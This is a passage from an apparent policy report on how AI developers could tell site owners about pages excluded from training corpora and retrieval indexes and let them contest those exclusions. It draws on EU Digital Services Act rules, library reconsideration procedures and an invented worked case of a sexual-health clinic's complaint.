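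A developer that wants to hide its sources can also reword them. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, found that existing tests became much weaker when a model was trained on paraphrases. They also point out that the court in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 copyright ruling, relied on documents and the company's admissions and considered no technical analysis of the model.

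Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence that a model trained on a text. The first is a canary, a random string that a publisher hides in a page before the crawler arrives. The publisher picks the canary at random from N possible strings, and the model's ranking of all N is based on the probability it assigns them. If the model never trained on the canary, the chance that it ranks in the top k is at most k/N. Accusing a model only when the canary ranks in the top 10 of 1,000 therefore gives a false accusation rate of no more than 1 percent. The second kind is a watermark, which works similarly by slightly favouring a secret set of words throughout a text. The third is extraction, in which a short prompt makes the model reproduce a long and distinctive passage.

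Authors must add canaries and watermarks before the crawl, so these can't help an author who becomes suspicious later. A cleaning step may also remove the hidden string and keep the article. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) proposes canaries that would survive paraphrasing, but tests them only in simulations.

None of these methods can prove that a document was excluded. A model that doesn't reproduce the clinic's page may still have been trained on it without retaining the wording. The clinic therefore has to rely on the developer's list and on whoever was able to check it.

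### Matching access to the material

The right level of access depends on what the filter removed.

| Excluded content | What the public can see | What stays restricted, and who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pages that failed a quality or format rule | Filter code and a searchable list of addresses, with the rules each page failed | Details that would help spammers, checked by an auditor |
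| Sites that opted out | Site names, and the date and wording of each opt-out | The training corpus, which an auditor searches for copies on other sites |
| Copyrighted books and articles | Titles, and proofs that they are absent from the committed training list | Full texts, which an auditor compares with the corpus to find altered copies |
| Private information | The rule, counts and error rates | A sample that an auditor reads on an isolated computer before the developer deletes it |
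| Hazardous instructions | The filter's purpose, counts and error rates, and the root of the removal list | The addresses and texts, which vetted specialists sample on isolated computers |
| Images that are illegal to possess | Counts, and the source of any list of known images used for matching | The images themselves, which only legally authorised bodies handle |
| Sites blocked from a retrieval index | Site names, reasons and a dated root for each version of the blocklist | Privacy delistings, which a data protection authority checks |

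## Handling a challenge to an exclusion

Once our clinic has shown that a filter dropped its page, it still needs a way to contest the decision. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina et al., 2025) argues that besides correcting single decisions, a complaint process makes clear who has to answer for a system's weaknesses, and the pattern of complaints helps the company find them.

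The researchers propose a measure, which in simplified form is

contestability = α × E + β × S + γ × (lowest success rate of any group),

where E records whether people can act on the explanations they receive, S records whether a challenge can change a decision or the system, and α, β and γ are weights. If large publishers won 60 percent of their challenges and small clinics won 5 percent, the last term would use the 5 percent. This favours developers who help the people least able to complain. But someone has to decide whose success counts, because a developer that rightly turned away every spammer would otherwise score zero on that term.

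No existing procedure for handling a challenge to an exclusion was designed for training corpora or retrieval indexes. Parts of such a procedure exist in European platform law, in public libraries and in the practice of researchers who withdraw datasets.

### What European law covers

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates companies that carry, store or help people find other people's content. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions through the DSA's complaint system to the platforms themselves, which reversed 30 percent of them. The clinic could use that system if a social network deleted its posts, but probably not if a filter dropped its web page. The table follows the text published by the Council of the European Union.

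| Duty | Who owes it | Does it help with a page missing from a corpus or index? |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of reasons (Article 17) | Hosting services, including online platforms | Probably not |
| Internal complaints (Article 20) | Online platforms, except most small companies | No |
| Outside dispute settlement (Article 21) | The same platforms | No |
| Assessment of systemic risks (Article 34) | Very large platforms and search engines | Only indirectly, and only for search |

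The Digital Services Act (DSA) defines a hosting service as one that stores information at the request of the person who provided it. A training corpus doesn't fit that definition because a developer's crawler copies pages whether or not their owners ask, and the DSA defines search engines separately. The rights in Articles 17 and 20 also concern content that a company restricts as illegal or contrary to its terms, not pages excluded for a low quality score. A site that hosts datasets would probably owe reasons to a user whose dataset it took down, but not to the owner of a page that the dataset left out.

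On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which gives OpenAI extra duties to meet by January 2027 (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that OpenAI's risk assessment should cover how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects publishers' visibility, because the DSA lists harm to media pluralism as a risk. Independent auditors will check the company's compliance, and approved researchers will be able to request its data. These duties might expose a pattern of missing health sites, but they don't entitle any one site to an appeal.

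A developer would therefore have to adopt most of the following procedure voluntarily.

### Telling people about an exclusion

Under Article 17, a company must give its reasons by the time a restriction takes effect. It must describe the restriction, the facts it relied on, any use of automation, the rule the content broke and the ways to appeal. The duty applies only if the company has the person's contact details, which a developer filtering a web crawl usually lacks.

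Direct notice still makes sense when a developer blocks a whole site by name, because each such decision can do a lot of damage and most sites publish a contact address. For single pages, a searchable list of removals that shows which rules each page failed is more practical. Husovec (2024) gives this graded approach some support in *Fair Moderation Process*, agreeing "to a limited extent" that more severe decisions should come with stronger procedural rights.

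The Stack, a collection of openly licensed source code from the BigCode project, has a lookup tool for people who object to their code being included, rather than excluded. Programmers can enter their GitHub username to see which of their projects are in the dataset, and ask BigCode to leave those projects out of later versions.

*A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2022) recommends announcing a dataset's withdrawal early enough for people to understand the reasons and appeal. In its fictional example, a laboratory withdraws FaceFeels, a set of six million face photographs, 30 days after the announcement. A developer could similarly publish its removal list a month before training, when mistakes are still easy to fix. Waiting a month is expensive if processors stand idle, so the developer should make its other preparations during that time.

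### Who may complain, and on what grounds

Article 20 covers complaints both from people whose content a platform restricted and from people who reported content that it left up. An exclusion procedure also needs to accept both kinds of complaint. A site's owner can prove control by placing a short code on the site. Someone whose diagnosis appears on another person's page can't do that, so the developer should accept proof of identity instead and then delete that proof.

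Deciding whether to hear people with no direct stake is harder. The New Jersey State Library's *Model Request for Removal/Reconsideration of Library Material Form and Procedures* (2025) reserves challenges for an "individual with a vested interest". Such a limit helps when outsiders file many complaints. *Preparing for the Worst but Hoping for the Best* (Solon, Montañez and colleagues, 2025) reports that American libraries have recently faced the highest number of book challenges on record. But a patients' association that owns none of the missing pages may still have the best evidence that a rule removes advice its members need.

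A developer can hear challenges about particular pages from their owners and affected individuals, and challenges to a rule from anyone with evidence of a pattern. *A Framework for Ethical Data Removal from Language Resources* (Luger, Mosquera-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) also offers a process for both communities and individuals who want their data removed, along with guidance for the hosts who decide on their requests. The researchers include staff of MLCommons and Common Crawl, and their example concerns speakers of languages with little digital text.

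The complaint form should ask what kind of mistake the complainant alleges, because each kind calls for different evidence.

| Ground | Example | Evidence that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| The facts are wrong | A website builder opted the clinic out without asking | The site's settings and the crawl log |
| The rule misfired | A filter against pornography removed advice on contraception | The page and the rule's stated purpose |
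| The rule is unjustified | A filter for school material removes most health advice for adults | Error rates, effects on groups and ablations |
| The developer kept something it should have removed | A page names a patient and her illness | The page, and the law, opt-out or rule that applies |

Libraries ask for specifics when someone challenges a work. The American Library Association's *Sample Reconsideration or Statement of Concern Form* includes questions about whether the complainant examined the whole work, what the work does well and what the library should do. A web form for challenging an exclusion could have fields for the web address, the grounds for the challenge and the desired outcome, and fill in the rest from the removal list. TSPA's *User Appeals*, a guide for content moderators, warns that a one-click appeal attracts many hopeless cases, while a long form discourages people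 who doubt that anyone will listen.

A complaint may also reach the wrong company, since several may have contributed to one exclusion. Balayn, Pi and colleagues (2024), in *From Stem to Stern*, call this the "many hands problem". The developer can usually identify the corpus maker whose filter dropped the page more easily than the clinic can. The developer should forward the complaint and tell the clinic that it has done so. It can also add the page to its own data, whatever the corpus maker decides.

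### Who reviews the complaint

The reviewer should not be the person who wrote or approved the rule. A colleague from another team costs little and has access to the logs, but has the same employer and perhaps the same assumptions. According to TSPA, reviewers who repeat the original process reach consistent decisions but can also repeat its mistakes, while those who consider extra context catch more errors but take longer.

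One trained person inside the company can handle most complaints about a single page. Under the DSA, platforms may use software to help handle a complaint, but qualified staff must supervise the decision. Disputes over a whole rule justify more reviewers. Alameda Free Library's *Reconsideration of Material Procedure* calls for a committee of at least three staff. Under the New Jersey model, a committee reports to the library's governing body, which must explain any decision that departs from the committee's recommendation. A company could easily adopt that arrangement, which would discourage managers from ignoring an awkward finding.

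An outside reviewer is more independent but costs more. The DSA lets users take a dispute to a certified body free or for a small fee, and a platform that loses pays the body's fees. Neither side has to accept the result.

Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 percent of concluded proceedings. Some of them work for User Rights, and the others work for a company that sells moderation software and advice. The 84.4 percent includes many cases that the complainant won because the platform never supplied the disputed content. Appeals Centre Europe, another dispute body, describes the same practice in its *Transparency Report* (2026) and calls the results "default decisions".

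Default decisions, which favor the user without a review of the content, can make platforms look much less accurate than they are. Eder and colleagues count over 7,000 default decisions by Appeals Centre Europe and about 3,000 decisions made after seeing the content. Users won 59 percent of the reviewed cases, but their success rate would be about 88 percent if both kinds were counted together.

The default rule is still worth copying. If a developer can't show why it removed the clinic's page, the clinic should win, because only the developer could have kept a record. There should be an exception for text the developer deleted to protect someone's privacy, where the rule it applied and the original reviewers' verdicts have to suffice.

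One weakness is that User Rights' recommendations are not binding. The final result matched them in nearly 90 percent of cases at TikTok but about 13 percent at Meta. A developer that sets up outside review should therefore promise in advance to follow the decisions. Luccioni and colleagues point out that if a company publicly commits to their framework, American regulators can generally enforce that commitment under laws against deceptive practices. The same reasoning could apply to a promise to follow a reviewer's decisions.

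### Deadlines and answers

Existing procedures set different time limits. Under the DSA, platforms must accept complaints for at least six months and answer "without undue delay", while a dispute body has 90 days, or 180 in highly complex cases. Alameda's library acknowledges a request within five business days, and the American Library Association's form promises a written result within 30 days. The FaceFeels laboratory answers within 15 days but ignores appeals that arrive more than 30 days after the withdrawal.

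A short deadline for complaints would be unfair to a clinic that learns of an exclusion a year later. A developer applies the filter again for each training run, so it can accept complaints at any time and apply corrections to the next run. It should publish the cutoff date for corrections to that run. For a retrieval index, 15 days is a reasonable time to resolve a complaint, since the correction itself takes little time.

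The developer also has to decide what happens while it considers the complaint. In Alameda, other copies of a challenged book stay available, so the complainant gains nothing from delay. Delay favours the developer when the complaint is about a missing page. But a page that reveals someone's illness can do harm every day it stays in the index, so the operator should hide it during the review. The operator can easily restore the page if the complaint fails.

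The answer should include the reason for the rule as well as the result. Moreira and colleagues cite a distinction between explanations that describe a decision and explanations that justify it, and only the second kind fully supports a challenge. For example, "Your page scored 2 and we required 3" describes the decision, while "We wanted school teaching material, and your page is advice for adults" gives the clinic a reason it can dispute.

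### Remedies

| Problem | Remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Page missing from an index | Restore it and test that a search finds it | It may still rank too low to appear in answers |
| Rule removes the wrong kind of page | Change the rule and rerun it on everything it removed | Later filters may drop some of the pages |
| Page missing from training data | Make it eligible for the next training run | The current model still hasn't learned from it |
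| Unwanted page in an index | Delete the entry and block its return | Copies on other sites |
| Unwanted data in a training corpus | Delete it and exclude it from future runs | The current model has already learned from it |

Adding one page to a corpus of billions will rarely change a model noticeably. The clinic gains more if the developer fixes the rule, because that can bring back thousands of pages on the same subject.

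*Why erasure requests don't require model retraining*, by Kota, a product manager at Microsoft, describes how privacy teams usually handle requests to remove personal data. They delete the source data wherever they store it and keep the person's data out of future training and fine-tuning, but they don't retrain the existing model. Kota argues that companies can guarantee and audit this kind of exclusion, whereas methods for making a model forget a particular record are not yet reliable.

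Kota attaches three conditions. The training must have been lawful, the request must come from a single person, and tests must show that the model isn't memorising or leaking data. If any condition isn't met, the company should reconsider retraining. This is a sensible compromise, but no regulator has tested it in an enforcement case. The person complaining can't easily check the third condition, so the developer should share the test's method and result.

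Regulators have sometimes gone further. Luccioni and colleagues describe a settlement in which Ever, a photo storage company, had to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with its users' photos, after the US Federal Trade Commission found that it had deceived its customers. That remedy is better suited to large-scale unlawful collection than to a single mistaken inclusion.

Removing data from the original corpus doesn't affect copies that others have downloaded. Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of face images, in 2019, but researchers went on to use the data in hundreds of papers. The Stack's terms address this by requiring users to update to the latest version its maintainers specify. The maintainers can't easily check who complies, but users at least learn that an older copy is out of date.

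A developer must also keep a record of what to exclude, or its next crawl will collect the same page again. The developer can store the page's address and a keyed hash of its text, which lets it recognise the page without keeping the contents.

### A clinic's complaint from start to finish

This case continues the example of the imaginary word list in the exclusion record, and every date and number in it is invented. The list removes any page containing three of its words, although its stated purpose protects health advice. Suppose the company uses the list for both its training corpus and its assistant's retrieval index.

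| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 May | The clinic finds that the word list removed 62 of its 180 pages. It complains that the rule misfired. |
| 6 May | The exclusions officer acknowledges the complaint and confirms that the clinic controls the site. |
| 12 May | A reviewer from another team reads the 62 pages with a nurse. They judge 58 to be health advice. Spammers have filled the comments on the other 4 with pornographic links. |
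| 15 May | The company answers the clinic and restores the 58 pages to the index. |
| 18 May to 5 June | Engineers test several repairs on removed pages that reviewers have already labelled. |
| 9 June | The head of training data approves version 2.4 of the rule. |
| 11 June | The company reruns the rule on all 4.0 million removed pages and updates the index. |
| 1 October | The next training run begins with the repaired rule. |

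The answer of 15 May could read:

> Our adult word list removed 62 of your pages because each contained at least three listed words. It is meant to remove pornography, not health advice. We were wrong about 58 pages, which are now back in our search index. The other four have pornographic links in their comments. If you delete the links, we will check those pages again within five days. We did not train our current model on your site. All 58 pages will pass this rule in our October training run, although other filters may still remove some. If you disagree, you can ask for an outside review.

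The officer could have closed the case there, but kept it open because the exclusion record shows that the rule removed 99,000 sexual health pages. Reviewers judged that 140 of a sample of 200 were wrongly removed. The engineers therefore compared four repairs. Two use the trained classifier that the team rejected in March because it wasn't ready.

| Repair | Wrongly removed pages restored | Pornographic or spam-filled pages let back in |
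|---|---|---|
| Exempt this clinic's site | 58 | 4 |
| Exempt all sexual health pages | 69,000 | 30,000 |
| Let the classifier decide on sexual health pages that the list flags | 62,000 | 3,000 |
| Let the classifier decide on every page that the list flags | 610,000 | 160,000 |

Exempting one clinic would leave every similar clinic with the same problem, while exempting all health pages would reward pornographic sites that pose as clinics. In the sample of 200 health pages, the classifier released 126 of the 140 that the list had wrongly removed and 6 of the 60 that it had rightly removed. The third row shows these results scaled up to 99,000 pages.

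The fourth repair would restore ten times as many pages, an estimated 160,000, but that estimate comes from only 16 pages in a random sample of 400. The true number could plausibly be anywhere from 80,000 to 240,000. The company adopts the third repair and orders a larger sample before deciding on the fourth.

In October, the quality classifier drops 19 of the clinic's 58 restored pages. The word list had failed by its own standard, whereas the classifier may be working as its developers intended. The clinic can complain again, but this time it would have to show that the classifier's standard is unjustified.

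### Publishing the results

Platforms covered by the DSA must publish the number of complaints, their grounds, the decisions, the median time taken to decide and the number of reversals, as well as indicators of their automated moderation's accuracy. A developer could publish the same figures for each rule, plus the number of pages restored for people who never complained. In the invented case, the developer would report one complaint, mostly upheld and answered after 11 days, with 58 pages restored directly and 65,000 through the repair.

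These figures can show which rules need attention. Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with platforms in 65 percent of cases where they had removed content under their rules on restricted goods, and in 70 percent of cases where they had left up content that users reported as hate speech. A developer that sees many successful complaints about one word list should check the list without waiting for more.

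People mostly appeal decisions they believe were wrong, so the reversal rate doesn't measure the filter's error rate. The 30 percent reversal rate on DSA platforms, for example, doesn't mean that 30 percent of all their decisions were mistakes. A low number of complaints doesn't show that the filter is accurate either, because people may not know about the exclusions.

### Individual complaints, group complaints and periodic review

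Most people affected by an exclusion will never learn of it. The imaginary word list wrongly removed about 720,000 pages. If the owners of one in 10,000 complained and the company restored only their pages, it would restore 72. The complaints would be far more useful as clues to what is wrong with the rule. Moreira and colleagues similarly warn that individual grievances may not address systemic harms unless someone aggregates them.

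| Method | What it finds well | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual complaint | Mistakes that the owner can recognise at once | Mistakes affecting people who never check | Staff time for each case |
| Group complaint | Patterns across many sites | Harm to people with no organisation | Gathering evidence, mostly at the group's expense |
| Periodic review of a rule | Common mistakes, whoever they affect | Rare mistakes, and harms the reviewers don't recognise | About 27 hours to read 400 random removals |

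A developer needs more than complaints, because repairing only what people complain about will favour groups with the time and knowledge to complain. In the invented case, the clinic's complaint led to the restoration of 62,000 wrongly removed health pages, but about 658,000 other pages stayed excluded, including dictionaries and novels whose owners had said nothing.

Periodic review can also miss errors concentrated in a small category. Sexual health pages made up only 2.5 percent of the word list's removals, so a random sample of 400 would contain about ten. Reviewers would probably judge seven of those removals wrong, but might not notice a pattern among the 72 errors in the whole sample. They knew to check these pages because the clinic had complained.

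If 40 clinics complain together and pool their results, they can show that the problem isn't caused by one badly built website, and the developer can answer them all with one investigation. The developer should review each major rule before every release, and sooner if several complaints about it succeed or a group presents evidence of a pattern.

The workload is manageable if trained staff handle individual complaints, complaints about the same rule go into one file, and only disputes over rules reach a committee or an outside body. User Rights' experience suggests that the developer should also explain clearly which complaints the process covers. User Rights had to declare 4,281 of 8,749 cases inadmissible, about half of them because they fell outside Article 21.

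### Spammers and propagandists

An open complaint system will also attract people whose pages a developer was right to remove. TSPA observes that blatant offenders rarely appeal, but search spammers are partly an exception because spam can be profitable. A spammer can clean up a page, win an appeal and put the spam back the next day. The developer can restore a cleaned-up page on probation and crawl it more often for a few months.

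The DSA has two protections against abuse that would transfer well. Platforms needn't send a statement of reasons to people who post deceptive commercial content in bulk. After a warning, they must also suspend processing complaints from anyone who frequently files manifestly unfounded ones. Before doing so, they must consider the number and proportion of unfounded complaints, how serious the misuse is and, if possible, what the person intended. The proportion matters because a federation of clinics may lose ten complaints out of 200 without abusing the system.

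Libraries set blunter limits on repeated challenges. Under the New Jersey model, nobody can challenge the same material again for at least a year. A developer could copy this rule, with exceptions for new evidence or a change to the page or the exclusion rule. *Self-Audit*, a checklist for Wisconsin libraries, also includes reasonable limits on requests that would disrupt normal work. The American Library Association's *Formal Reconsideration* advises libraries to record the time and money they spend handling abuse of the process. Similar records would help a developer show that a limit is necessary.

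Propaganda sites can appeal too, but an appeal does not entitle them to readmission. If an operator excludes a network for publishing the same false claims on 150 sites, it can show examples and reject the appeal. If the operator can't give a reason that it would also apply to a site with the opposite politics, the propagandist has exposed a real problem with the exclusion.

A complaint system can also lead to more removals. When Appeals Centre Europe reviewed content that platforms had left up, it sided with the person who wanted action in 63 percent of cases. When it reviewed content that platforms had removed, it sided with the person whose content it was in 52 percent of cases.

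### The developer's freedom to choose

Developers can object that choosing text is an editorial decision, like a publisher's choice of manuscripts. In 2014 a federal judge in New York dismissed a suit by pro-democracy activists who accused the Chinese search engine Baidu of keeping their writing out of its results, holding that the First Amendment protected Baidu's choices. A law that ordered a company to include particular health sites would face the same objection.

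This procedure lets the developer choose the criteria. A company may decide to train only on school textbooks, and a clinic that complains about the exclusion will lose. But the company can't announce one purpose and apply another without explaining itself. Libraries similarly choose their books freely within a collection policy, and *Self-Audit* recommends judging a challenged item by that policy. The comparison has limits, since a public library is a government body with duties that a private company doesn't have.

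The objection is strongest against a legal duty to justify the criteria themselves, because officials or judges would then have to decide what counts as good text. It is weaker against a duty to correct factual errors, and weaker still when a company has voluntarily promised to hear complaints. It also has little force against a person who wants private medical details removed, because that claim rests on privacy law, not on the developer's idea of quality.

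The size of the service also matters. A small laboratory can train a model only on poetry, and everyone else can use another model. But if an assistant with hundreds of millions of users can't find sexual health clinics, many people will never see the clinics' advice, and appearing in a smaller competitor's index won't make up for that. The case for requiring a hearing is therefore stronger for the largest retrieval systems than for training corpora in general. The DSA already uses size to decide which search engines must publish an assessment of their risks.
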